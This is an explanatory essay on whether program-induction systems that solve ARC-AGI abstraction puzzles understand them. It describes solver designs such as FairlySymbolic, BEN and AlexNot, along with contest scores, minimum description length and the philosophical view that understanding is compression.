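# Do program-induction systems that solve abstraction puzzles understand them, or only find a short program that fits?

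## The puzzles, the programs and the question

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, or ARC-AGI) is a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test machine reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Some AI systems do this by program induction, which means they infer a program that reproduces all the examples and then run it on the new grid. These systems often find the right answer, but people who agree on how they work still disagree about whether they understand the puzzles.

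In one puzzle, for example, every plus-shaped cluster of yellow cells turns light blue. The solver is not told this rule and sees only three example pairs of grids. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) print the short program that their system returned, which repaints cells with a basic operation called set_cell. The program turns all three example inputs into the matching outputs, and it also produces the correct answer for a new grid, which the test had withheld.

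Some observers will say that the machine understands the puzzle because it found the rule, expressed it in a form anyone can check, and applied it to a new case. Others will say that it only tried programs until one matched three pictures, and that it has no concept of a plus sign.

### What a puzzle asks for

An ARC puzzle, or task, consists of two to six solved pairs of input and output grids, called demonstrations, and one or more test inputs. A grid measures at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, gives the contest rules in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. A solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt counts only if every cell is correct. The scorers compare only grids, so finding the correct rule earns no credit by itself. A solver that reaches the right grid by luck or by a mistaken rule gets the same credit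 as one that found the intended rule, meaning the rule the puzzle's author had in mind.

To keep the puzzles fair, their designers use only core knowledge, the concepts that nearly all humans are thought to share, such as objects, number and simple spatial relations. Each puzzle also has its own rule. Case and Danger point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that this is awkward for both main traditions in AI. People who build symbolic systems, which are explicit code with no neural network, cannot write the rules in beforehand. A neural network normally learns from very large numbers of examples, and here it gets six at most. People cope well by comparison. The median human attempt takes 2.3 minutes, and a human study described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) found that every task in the second version was solvable by people with no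 prior training.

There have been three versions. Some puzzles in the original, ARC-AGI-1, turned out to be solvable by brute force, that is, by trying huge numbers of candidate programs. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the designers removed those puzzles, calibrated the difficulty on human test-takers and usually combined two or more rules in a single puzzle. The second version has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) explains that another 240 stay hidden, of which 120 are "semi-private" and also used for the public leaderboard, while the other 120 are private and decide the contest. A contest entry has to work through all 240 in twelve hours, on four modest graphics processors and without the internet. Scores are not strictly comparable across the different sets, or between contest hardware and a commercial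 data centre.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a set of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people needed the first time they played the game. The games come without demonstrations, so the player has to produce its own evidence by acting.

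### Writing a program or giving the grid

A solver can answer a static puzzle in two ways. In program induction, it writes a program that generates the output grid. The program may be in an ordinary programming language such as Python, or in a special-purpose language made up of primitives (basic operations such as "sort" or "find objects") and rules for combining them. In what ARC researchers call transduction, the solver predicts the output grid directly, cell by cell. ARC Prize gave its 2024 first prize for papers to a study that combined the two.

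Anyone can check a program before using it on the test grid, by running it on the demonstrations and seeing whether it reproduces them, but a directly predicted grid can't be checked this way. A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it gives its grid, and the reasoning may even state the rule correctly, but nobody can execute English on the demonstrations. Contest entrants make use of this difference. Nguyen and Trinh had one of their models write a Python program after each grid it predicted, tested the program on the demonstrations, and found that programs that passed supplied a second answer of high precision.

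But a program that reproduces every demonstration can still get the test wrong. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compared the two methods using one language model (Gemini 3.5 Flash) on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The model solved 93 tasks when it gave grids directly. When it had to write programs, in a language of 91 functions that the researchers had built, the best setup solved 68. The comparison somewhat favours direct prediction, which was allowed more model calls. The failures are more informative than the totals. On 28 tasks only direct prediction succeeded, and for 27 of those the researchers had at least one program that reproduced every demonstration but got the test wrong. Programs that failed on the demonstrations got the test right at most twice in any batch of 120 tasks.

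So a program can fit everything the solver has seen without being the intended rule. A short fit is a program that reproduces the demonstrations in few bits, whether or not it captures the intended rule. If the program relies on some other pattern that happens to hold in all the demonstrations, the solver has found an unintended rule. The dispute is over whether finding a short fit is ever enough for understanding, and if not, what is missing.

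### The scores in December 2026

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% on the private set, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier. Four teams passed ARC Prize's target of 85%. Commercial models, which do not have to fit on contest hardware, score even higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on software that lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. On the standard set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare companies, Faisal gives 70.3% for the same model and 81.2% for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

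The press coverage does not make clear how much Chen's entry relies on symbolic systems. Faisal credits the year's progress as a whole to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" (adjusting a system to each puzzle during the test), but does not say how much each contributed.

The history of the contest suggests that neural networks contribute most to the results. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) recounts that purely symbolic systems, many of which enumerated programs up to a maximum length, dominated from 2020 to 2022. In 2024 the best private score on the first version rose from 33% to 55.5%, and by then the vast majority of entrants used neural architectures. The 2025 winner, NVARC, was a small language model that output grids directly. Its makers trained it on millions of samples, mostly from synthetic puzzles, and it trained again on each new puzzle's demonstrations during the test.

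Case and Danger built their solver, AlexNot, to find out how far one can get without a neural network. It looks for the programs that best compress the demonstrations, and a person can read every step. It scores well below the leading solvers and uses about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task.

| System | What it is | ARC-AGI-2 score | Task set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | Commercial language model | 95.8% | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
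| Fields Model, 2026 winner | Open-source system that runs offline | 91.25% | Private | Faisal |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 2026 entry | Language model with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% | Semi-private | Nguyen and Trinh |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | Symbolic and neural solvers together | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard | Case and Danger |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | Neural network that gives grids | 24.03% | Private | Nguyen and Trinh |
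| AlexNot alone | Symbolic system | 13.33% | Public | Case and Danger |

Case and Danger take the combined score of 31.53% as a sign that neural and symbolic methods work better together than separately. They may be right, but the margin is thin. Nguyen and Trinh ran the released NVARC model by itself and got an average of 28.96% on the semi-private set. If Case and Danger used the same version, AlexNot added about two and a half points. Nguyen and Trinh also found that the scores from repeated runs of a single NVARC configuration have a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

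Systems made only of explicit code, for which the question of understanding is simplest to ask, are therefore not known to be the ones with high scores. A finding about a language model that writes programs may not hold for a symbolic search, or vice versa.

Nobody seriously disputes the high scores. The disagreement is over whether performance, the score on a test, shows competence, the general ability that the test's designers want to measure. ARC Prize itself sees a gap between the two. In its technical report on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it concedes that even carefully built static puzzle sets can become open to overfitting once developers produce training data aimed directly at them. Case and Danger also repeat Chollet's point that a brute-force search with no intelligence could solve any task if it had unlimited resources, so a score means little unless one knows what resources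 went into it.

### What, exactly, might understand

Even if the program and the answer are both right, the "it" in "it understands the puzzle" could refer to at least four things, and the claim needs different evidence for each.

One obvious candidate for what understands the puzzle is the program that the system found, because it is short and legible and, when all goes well, expresses the intended rule. But a program is a text, like a recipe, and few people would say that a recipe understands cooking. It may be better to think of the program as what someone who understood the puzzle would know.

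The search procedure puts candidate programs together, tests them and keeps the better ones. In the tests described here, it improved on a good starting program but did not find one by itself. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues ran their search with the same 91 functions but no language model, and in three separate runs it found no program that reproduced the demonstrations for any of the 120 tasks. When they started it from one program that the language model had already written, it raised the number of solved tasks by about ten, with no further calls to the model. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2 (2026)* reports a similar control in which a genetic search that started from random programs found no exact fit, though this result deserves less weight because the set-up changed during development.

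That points to a third candidate, the whole system, in which a language model proposes programs, a search varies them, and a test against the demonstrations filters them. Credit for a success belongs to the combination, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues draw the same conclusion about where the value of their programs comes from. But then much of whatever understanding there is could lie in the language model, which learned from an enormous body of human writing, and the short program would be only its visible product. AlexNot is the cleaner case because it consists entirely of code that a person can inspect.

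The last candidate is the designer who wrote that code. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues derived their 91 functions from a conceptual analysis of the 1,000 training tasks. They did not look at the evaluation tasks, so they cannot have built in the answer to any of them, but they did decide in advance which operations would be easy to express in a short program. A primitive that finds objects, for example, contains a decision about what an object is, so a system that uses it does not have to make that decision. AlexNot similarly relies on pattern-matchers that embody core knowledge. One can answer that human solvers also bring concepts they did not invent, and that ARC was designed with this in mind. That answer has some force, but it leaves open how much of the work a designer can do before the designer should get the credit for a solution.

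Arguments about these systems often shift between different candidates for what understands the puzzle. A defender cites a clean five-line program as proof of understanding. A critic replies that the search that produced it was blind. The defender says the search is only one part of the system, and the critic says the clever part came from whoever chose the primitives. All four remarks can be true together, because the first is about the program, the second about the search, the third about the whole system, and the fourth about the person who chose the primitives.

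## How a symbolic system searches for a short program

Most symbolic solvers for ARC follow the same basic cycle. The solver breaks each grid into parts, builds candidate programs from primitives, runs every candidate on the demonstrations and scores the results. It keeps the best candidates, varies them and repeats the cycle until a program fits or time runs out. Then it runs the best program on the test input. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* documents each step for FairlySymbolic, a current solver with no neural component.

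### From coloured cells to objects

An ARC grid is stored as a table of digits, with one digit for each colour. The table doesn't mark where one shape ends and the next begins, so the solver must first parse it into a list of things that a program can refer to. FairlySymbolic's parser picks a background colour, groups the remaining cells into objects, and records the colour, size, position and shape of each. It also records relations between objects, such as whether one touches another, encloses it or lies in the same row.

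The same grid usually allows several parses. Suppose two green squares touch only at a corner. A parser that treats only horizontal and vertical neighbours as connected finds two objects, while one that also accepts diagonal neighbours finds one. Moving a shape takes a single operation if the parser has made it one object, but may take many if the parser has split it into cells. But if the rule moves the two green squares in different directions, a parser that merges them loses the distinction the rule depends on.

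FairlySymbolic's search varies the parser's 44 settings along with the program. Another component, the projector, draws the transformed objects back onto a grid and determines details such as which of two overlapping objects is on top. A candidate solution therefore consists of a parser, a program and a projector, and the solver evaluates them together by the grid they produce.

### Proposing, running and scoring

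A program in FairlySymbolic is a list of rules, normally no more than five. Each rule combines a selector, which picks out objects by some property ("the largest object", "everything that touches red"), with one of 55 kinds of action, such as recolouring, moving or copying. A rule can also include a condition on how many objects the selector returns, and a program can end with one operation on the whole grid, such as a rotation.

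In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, coloured dots lie scattered around a grey bar. In the output, the dots have moved up against the bar and turned grey. The search found a program with two rules. One slides the smaller objects towards the largest one until something blocks them, and the other turns everything grey except the background. The program reproduces all three demonstrations, and its first attempt at the test grid was correct. It refers only to "the largest object", which happens to be the bar in all these grids, and contains no reference to a bar.

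The solver starts by quickly enumerating very simple programs, trying them with a handful of preset parsers. It combines the promising ones with some randomly generated programs to form a population of 40. It then runs each program on the demonstration inputs and compares the output grids with the correct ones.

Only an exact match on every demonstration counts as a fit. But almost all candidates fail that test, and a search that knew only "fits" or "does not fit" would have little to steer by. So the scoring also measures how wrong a wrong grid is:

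d = d_o + 0.3 d_p

Here d_o measures how much the objects in the two grids differ (in number, colour, shape and position), and d_p measures the number of wrong cells. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A program that moves the right shape to the right place in the wrong colour therefore scores much better than one that produces a jumble, even if both get many cells wrong.

The best candidates survive unchanged into the next generation. The rest of that generation comes from mutation, which makes a random change such as swapping a selector or deleting a rule, and from crossover, which joins part of one program to part of another. When the solver picks parents, it compares them on one kind of error at a time, in random order, so a program that is good at only one aspect of the puzzle can still be chosen. Random changes can easily produce code that does not run. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for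 ARC-AGI-2* avoids this with a fixed-width program language, in which no mutation or crossover can break a program's structure.

FairlySymbolic measured how much these devices contribute, using the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and two minutes for each puzzle. The full system solved 184. With a coarse score that only counted exactly reproduced demonstrations, it solved 153, even though this score was faster to compute and left time for 50% more generations. When the solver drew programs at random instead of varying the good ones, it solved 107. The random search found programs that fit every demonstration for only 98 puzzles, so some of its correct answers must have come from programs that got at least one demonstration wrong.

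Once a program fits every demonstration, the solver ranks it by simplicity, measured by the number of rules and their arguments. It tries deleting rules one at a time and keeps each deletion that does no harm. It also uses leftover time to look for a program that fits with fewer rules. Before choosing a program, the solver checks for colours that occur in the input of only one demonstration. If it finds one, it removes the rules that mention that colour and runs the program again. A program that no longer fits gets a penalty, which takes priority over brevity, presumably because a rule that names such a colour may be a patch for a single example.

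The solver then runs the winning program on the test input and uses the output as its first attempt. For the second attempt, it mirrors or transposes the whole puzzle, searches again from scratch, undoes the transformation on the resulting answers, and picks the most common one that differs from the first attempt.

A program that fits every demonstration can still fail on the test grid. In another ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the program selects isolated cells and extends lines from them until they meet another object, which reproduces all four demonstrations. The test grid contains extra cells that happen to align with these lines, so the program draws incorrect connections that no demonstration had ruled out. On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, FairlySymbolic fitted 164 of the 400 puzzles and solved 110. On that of ARC-AGI-2, it fitted 10 of 120 and solved three. Raising the time limit on ARC-AGI-2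 from 14 to 64 minutes a puzzle increased the number of fits from seven to ten, but the number of solved puzzles stayed at three.

Better primitives did help, at least on the easier puzzles. An earlier version of the system solved 36.9% of the test grids in ConceptARC, a set of 160 simpler puzzles sorted by concept. Its developers examined the failures and added the missing operations by hand, which raised the score to 99.4%. The extended language then raised the score on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set from 73 puzzles to 110, although they had not aimed it at those puzzles. It did not change the score on ARC-AGI-2. The search procedure acquired none of the added concepts by itself.

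### Measuring length in bits

Shorter programs were also more reliable. Of the single-rule programs that fitted an ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle, 95% also solved the test, compared with 47% of those with four or more rules. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* gives two possible reasons for the gap. Hard puzzles may need long programs, and there are far more long programs that could fit by accident.

Counting rules is a rough way to measure length. The minimum description length principle, a method from statistics, does it more exactly, in bits. Ferré (2021), in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, applied it to these puzzles. The quantity to minimise is

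L = L(M) + L(D|M)

where M is the program (or "model") and D is the data, which for present purposes means the demonstration outputs, with the inputs taken as given. L(M) is the number of bits needed to write the program down. L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to write down whatever in the data the program fails to predict. Their sum is the description length.

A program that reproduces every output leaves nothing to correct, so L(D|M) is zero and the total is the length of the program. An almost correct program also needs a list of corrections, which adds to the total. The outputs could instead be listed cell by cell, without a program. With ten equally likely colours, each cell takes about 3.3 bits, so a 10-by-10 grid takes about 332 bits. A 60-bit program that generates three such grids compresses the data because it replaces nearly 1,000 bits of listing.

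Ferré's solver can use the same arithmetic to decide how to parse a grid, because it describes input grids as well as outputs. In one puzzle, a small yellow square is on top of a larger red one. The solver can describe this as a red square with four cells corrected to yellow, or as a yellow square with twelve cells corrected to red. The first description is shorter, so the solver treats the red square as the object and looks for further structure from there. Limited to points and rectangles and 30 seconds per puzzle, it solved 29 of the 400 training puzzles and 6 of the 400 evaluation puzzles. In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023), Ferré developed the approach further and found that the learned models resembled the "natural programs" that people produce.

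Bits also translate into probabilities. If someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for every bit, the chance of producing a particular program M of L(M) bits is 2^(-L(M)). If the program needs corrections, generating them the same way multiplies that chance by 2^(-L(D|M)). In Bayesian terms, the first factor is the prior probability of the program, and the second is the probability of the data if the program is right. Their product halves with each extra bit, so the program with the shortest total description is also the most probable.

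A constructed example is small enough to work by hand. Each input is a row of three colour codes and each output is a single code. There are two demonstrations:

- (2,5,8) gives 5
- (1,4,7) gives 4

The test row is (3,6,9). Programs are written in a language called A, where each symbol takes 4 bits, enough to pick one of 16 equally likely symbols. The program "middle input" returns the code in the middle position. The program "middle sort input" sorts the codes by size and then returns the middle one. The symbol "input" takes no argument, so it marks the end of a program.

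| Program in language A | L(M) | Output on the demonstrations | L(D\|M) | Weight 2^(-L) | Answer for (3,6,9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle input | 8 bits | 5 and 4, both correct | 0 bits | 1/256 | 6 |
| middle sort input | 12 bits | 5 and 4, both correct | 0 bits | 1/4,096 | 6 |
| first input | 8 bits | 2 and 1, both wrong | at least 8 bits | at most 1/65,536 | 3 |

"Middle input" and "middle sort input" both fit, but "middle input" is 4 bits shorter, which makes it 2^4, or 16, times as probable. If these were the only two programs under consideration, "middle input" would have a probability of 16/17, about 94%, and "middle sort input" about 6%. "First input" is as short as "middle input", but it gets two outputs wrong and each correction takes at least 4 bits, so it is at most 1/256 as probable. A bare list of the two correct outputs would also take 8 bits, no more than "middle input",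 but it wouldn't provide an output for a new row.

The preference doesn't affect the score here, since both fitting programs answer 6. The codes in every row are in ascending order, so the code in the middle position is also the middle one by size, and the example doesn't distinguish the two rules. The odds of 16 to 1 are also specific to language A, because a language with other primitives would give the same two rules different odds.

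### Trying every chain of operations

The formula ranks the programs that a solver has found, but it does not help to find them. The simplest way to find them is to try all programs in order of length. This is easy at first for language A, which has at most 256 programs of two symbols and 4,096 of three. But it has up to about a million programs of five symbols and a trillion of ten. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, call this combinatorial explosion the main obstacle to program search, just as the need for huge amounts of data is the main obstacle to training neural networks.

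Exhaustive search won the first public ARC contest, held in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The winner wrote 142 elementary grid transformations by hand. The solver searched for chains of these transformations that turned the demonstration inputs into the outputs, then applied those chains to the test input. There are 2.9 million possible chains of three and 407 million of four, which a computer can get through if the code is fast. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that solvers of this kind sometimes relied on heavily optimised low-level code for this reason.

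The winning entry solved about a fifth of the 100 hidden puzzles. (Ferré gives 20%, Knoop and Chollet 19%, and *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* about 21%.) Ferré quotes its maker as saying "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

The approach could still improve, though. An ensemble of the contest's two best entries scored 31%, and by 2024 refined versions of the same idea reached 36%. Knoop and Chollet judged that brute force alone could reach at least 50%. They also described a system in which the language model GPT-4o wrote 2,048 Python programs for each puzzle and a checker ran them on the demonstrations. It scored 43%. Its accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each further gain required multiplying that number again. They estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more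 than 100 million programs per puzzle. A neural network proposed the programs in that system, but accuracy follows the same kind of curve when a symbolic enumerator generates them.

People plainly do not solve the puzzles by running through millions of programs. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* compares puzzle solving with chess, where strong human players consider few continuations because they recognise the kind of position they are in, and concludes that better abstraction means less search. Whether or not less search is a sign of understanding, solver designers have a practical reason to want it, and much of their work since 2020 has gone into shrinking the search.

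### Matching objects before searching

BEN, a solver that Witt, Dumančić and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the search by splitting up the puzzle. Duifs (2026) rebuilt it and describes how it works in *Optimized Concept Learning in BEN*. BEN divides the input and output grids into objects and pairs each input object with the output object it most resembles. Then it looks for a transformation that turns one into the other, such as a shift or a change of colour. This is a much smaller problem than explaining the whole grid at once. BEN gives priority to the transformations that account for the most pairs.

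BEN then works out when each transformation applies. If some objects turned red and others did not, it looks for the simplest condition that covers every object that changed and none that stayed the same. It builds the condition from properties such as colour, size, position and rank among the objects in the grid.

Often several conditions are equally simple. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, an object's colour depends on its size. The largest object also happens to have the highest vertical coordinate in every demonstration, but not in the test grid. "Is the largest" and "has the highest coordinate" each use one property, so they have the same description length. The original BEN was equally likely to pick either, and it got the test wrong if it picked the coordinate. To separate such conditions, Duifs's new version counts how often each property appears across all the conditions for a puzzle and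 reduces the description length of the common ones by up to 40%. This favours size over position, and the new version solves the puzzle.

The discount encodes the designer's judgement about what makes a rule natural. The solver did not discover this judgement, but it is sensible, because a property that explains several things in a puzzle is less likely to be a coincidence.

With this and two other changes to how BEN breaks ties, the rebuilt solver went from 32 to 36 solved puzzles out of 400, without losing any it had solved before. The original BEN had solved 90. Duifs attributes the gap mainly to the early stages, especially a crude parser that groups cells only if they share a colour and an edge. A search over conditions can't find a rule about objects that the parser never formed. If Duifs is right, poor parsing accounts for many times more unsolved puzzles than the four gained by better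 tie-breaking.

### AlexNot

AlexNot, the solver that Case and Danger built without a neural network, combines most of these ideas. They measure how well a program compresses the demonstrations by its error and its complexity, which correspond to L(D|M) and L(M). They argue that understanding consists of this kind of compression.

AlexNot, like FairlySymbolic, uses an evolutionary search, which improves a set of candidate programs by variation and selection instead of trying every program in order. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search. They embody core knowledge, and Case and Danger give movement, counting and "same-different" as examples. In their scheme, the pattern-matchers stand in for intuition because, before any program has run, they make some programs more likely to be proposed than others.

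AlexNot also keeps many hypotheses and returns an approximate Bayesian distribution over answers. A solver that kept only the shortest fit would, in the example above, store "middle input" and discard "middle sort input". Keeping both helps when several programs fit, because the solver can add up the weights of all the programs that produce the same grid. In the example, both fitting programs give the answer 6, with a combined weight of 17/4,096. If they disagreed, the less probable answer would still be available for the second attempt that the contest rules allow.

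Case and Danger also built a variant, AlexNot-ODE, that recovers known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business. Even the correct equation doesn't fit noisy data exactly, so L(D|M) stays above zero and the search has to trade accuracy against brevity. The demonstrations in ARC contain no noise, so among programs that fit them exactly, the search only has to compare length.

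AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in the public ARC-AGI-2 set, at 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger describe this as on a par with the top three contest entries of 2025. ARC Prize lists those entries at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, so AlexNot's score is just above third place and well below first. The contest entries, however, were scored on private puzzles. Case and Danger put AlexNot's cost at $0.000035 per puzzle, while ARC Prize lists 20 cents per puzzle for the contest entries, more than 5,000 times as much.

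AlexNot's speed also made it practical to combine it with NVARC, the neural solver that won in 2025. AlexNot gets through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, which leaves NVARC nearly all of the twelve hours allowed. Most of their joint score of 31.53% probably comes from NVARC.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles with no neural help and very little computing time, while FairlySymbolic solved three of the same puzzles with up to 64 minutes for each. An evolutionary search can therefore find working programs for some of these puzzles without a language model to start it off. Both systems vary programs and test them against the demonstrations, but they differ in their program languages, their scoring and the guidance their designers wrote. Nobody has swapped these parts between the systems, so it isn't possible to say which part accounts for AlexNot's lead.

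Imbue (2026), an AI company, also evolves programs by selecting good ones and mutating them, but uses a language model to write the mutations. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this scored 95% on the same public set. The cycle of selection and mutation itself helped considerably, multiplying the scores of two weaker models, Gemini 3 Flash by 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 by 2.8. But the gap between 13% and 95% suggests that results also depend heavily on what proposes the mutations.

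## The view that finding the short program is understanding

Designers of ARC solvers can prefer short programs simply because such programs give the right answer more often. Some researchers go much further and hold that to understand something is to have a short description of it. On this view, a solver that finds a short program for a puzzle has, to that extent, understood the puzzle. The mathematician Chaitin (2005) wrote in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!"

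In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) use Johannes Kepler to illustrate the appeal of the compression view, though they do not accept it as it stands. Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. Anyone who has the laws and a few measurements can calculate where Mars was on a given night instead of looking it up. Most people would say Kepler understood the planets better than Brahe did. Defenders of the compression view say this is because he had the shorter description.

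### The argument

The case for the view has three premises:

1. Data with no pattern in them have no short description.
2. Someone who has found a short description of some data has therefore found a pattern in them.
3. Finding the pattern and being able to use it is all that understanding adds to memory.

The claim about patternless data follows from counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n-10) programs more than 10 bits shorter. Each program produces at most one output, so these programs can produce fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings. The three 10-by-10 grids in the earlier example take nearly 1,000 bits to list, and there are fewer than 2^61 programs of 60 bits or less. If someone coloured the grids at random, the chance that any of those programs would reproduce them is less than 1 in 2^900. This holds for any programming language, provided nobody chose it after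 seeing the grids.

Chaitin does not count a program as an explanation if it is as long as the data it reproduces. He traces the point to the philosopher Leibniz, who observed in 1686 that any finite set of points fits some equation, but that the equation is extremely complex if the points are random. Similarly, some program will always reproduce a puzzle's demonstrations, because a program can simply contain the output grids and print them, but such a program is as long as the data.

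When a solver finds a 60-bit program that reproduces 1,000 bits of grids, the grids almost certainly have a pattern. The program must use that pattern, because 60 bits are too few to store the cells. The solver has therefore found a pattern in the demonstrations, though not necessarily the intended rule.

Most of the dispute is about the comparison with memory, which is a philosophical claim, not a mathematical one. A pupil who has memorised the answers to ten sums can repeat them, while a pupil who understands addition can also do an eleventh. According to the compression view, understanding addition is just having a general rule and being able to apply it. Someone who thinks understanding also requires grasping why the rule holds, or a conscious experience of seeing the point, will accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion.

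### From prediction to understanding

The mathematics began as a theory of prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that takes every possible program into account instead of looking for a single best one. Zenil (2019), in *Compression is Comprehension*, gives the central formula:

AP(s) = Σ 2^(-|p|), summed over every program p for which U(p) = s

The algorithmic probability of some data is the chance that a computer that can run any program will output the data when given a program written by tossing coins, one toss per bit. Zenil's example is the number π. Someone who guesses its first 2,400 digits at random has a 1 in 10^2400 chance of getting them all right. If a 1,000-bit program can compute those digits, the chance of tossing that program is about 1 in 10^301, which is larger by a factor of about 10^2099. Data with a short program are therefore far more probable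 than data without one.

Solomonoff's method predicts how data continue by comparing the total weight of the programs that produce each possible continuation. Short programs get the most weight, so the prediction mostly follows the shortest programs that fit. No computer can do this exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will finish. Practical systems can only approximate it, as AlexNot does on a very small scale when it adds up the weights of the programs that give the same grid.

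Chaitin used the same mathematics to explain what understanding is. He treats a scientific theory as a program that calculates the facts, and argues that we understand something only if we can program it. He says that people understood things before there were computers but couldn't measure how well, and that we now can, by the degree of compression.

Chaitin calls a program elegant if no shorter program in the same language produces the same output. He proved that one needs axioms of about N bits to prove that an N-bit program is elegant. Suppose a small set of axioms could prove that a much longer program is elegant. Then a program only slightly longer than the axioms could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof that the long program is elegant, run the long program and return its output. It would be shorter than the elegant program but produce the same output, which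 is a contradiction. A solver with a small language whose programs always finish can avoid this limit by trying every shorter program. In general, though, nobody can be sure of having the shortest program, so holders of the view have to say that understanding grows with compression, not that it begins when the shortest program is found.

The computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber extended the idea to intelligence in general. Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions to define an ideal agent. In 2006 he founded a prize for whoever compresses a file of Wikipedia text the most, on the premise that the ability to compress is equivalent to intelligence. Schmidhuber used compression to explain curiosity. In papers from 2006 onwards, he described artificial agents that earn a reward whenever they find a better way to compress what they have observed,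 which leads them to seek data with patterns they can find but have not yet found.

Language models made the idea popular among engineers. As Queloz and Beckmann recount, Ilya Sutskever, a leading architect of these models, argues that a network trained to predict the next word has to compress its training text, and that compressing it well enough requires finding the rules of the world the text describes. His example is a detective story. A model that has only learned which words tend to occur together might predict that the butler did it, but a model that reliably names the culprit must have worked out the facts, lies and motives of that case.

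A good predictor can be turned into a good compressor, but the reverse may not hold. If a model gives the next word a probability of 1/2, a suitable code can record the word in 1 bit, and if the probability is 1/1,024, the code needs 10 bits. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that next-word predictors are equivalent, up to a small constant, to compressors that preserve the order of their inputs. He also proved that the equivalence needs this order condition if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally assume that such functions exist. If they do, some methods compress data well but cannot be converted into equally good predictors. This is a reason to keep the words "and being able to use it" in the argument, because a short description that yields no predictions is of little help with a new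 grid.

### Wilkenfeld's account

Philosophers have mostly described understanding in terms such as grasping connections or giving explanations. Wilkenfeld introduced compression into the debate in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). He starts with his own logic students, who on the morning of an exam may be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, including a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. He can still produce the proof, because he remembers a few basic facts and rules and knows how to work out the rest. In his view, understanding logic consists of this ability.

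By Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a subject better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. She stores this description, called the kernel, and also needs a process for unpacking it. Wilkenfeld measures the description's length by the minimum description length principle, as the puzzle solvers do.

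The requirement that the information be useful excludes someone who can list the fonts in a logic textbook. The requirement that the description be short excludes a fellow student of Wilkenfeld's who memorised an entire proof for an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost, whereas a trained logician could have reconstructed it. Both could write out the same proof, but the logician would need to remember much less.

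A critic suggested to Wilkenfeld that compression adds nothing to his account, and that understanding could be defined simply as useful knowledge. He replies that understanding has to be generative. Someone who can derive one new consequence from a theory does not understand it as well as someone who can produce whole new proofs. He argues that if understanding depends on how much a person can produce from what she has stored, it depends on the ratio between the two, which is compression.

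The account answers the objection that a puzzle solver's program is only a text, like a recipe. On this account, the program would be the kernel, and understanding would also require a process that unpacks it. In FairlySymbolic, that process consists of the parser, the projector and the code that runs the rules.

Wilkenfeld sets no condition on how someone acquires the kernel, and he accepts that a person can come to understand something by luck. On his account, the blind, random mutations by which an evolutionary search finds its programs therefore do not count against a solver's understanding.

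Suppose that 22 measurements containing random errors lie close to a parabola. A tenth-degree curve passes closer to them, and it can take fewer bits to record than the parabola together with 22 separate corrections. Wilkenfeld concedes that the tenth-degree curve is then better for understanding those measurements alone. The parabola is better for understanding how they fit into the wider world, because it predicts further measurements more accurately. ARC demonstrations contain no random errors, but a similar distinction applies, since a solver compresses the demonstrations and is scored on a grid that is not among them. By Wilkenfeld's reasoning, a program that fits the demonstrations but fails the test may still amount to some understanding of the demonstrations, though not of the puzzle.

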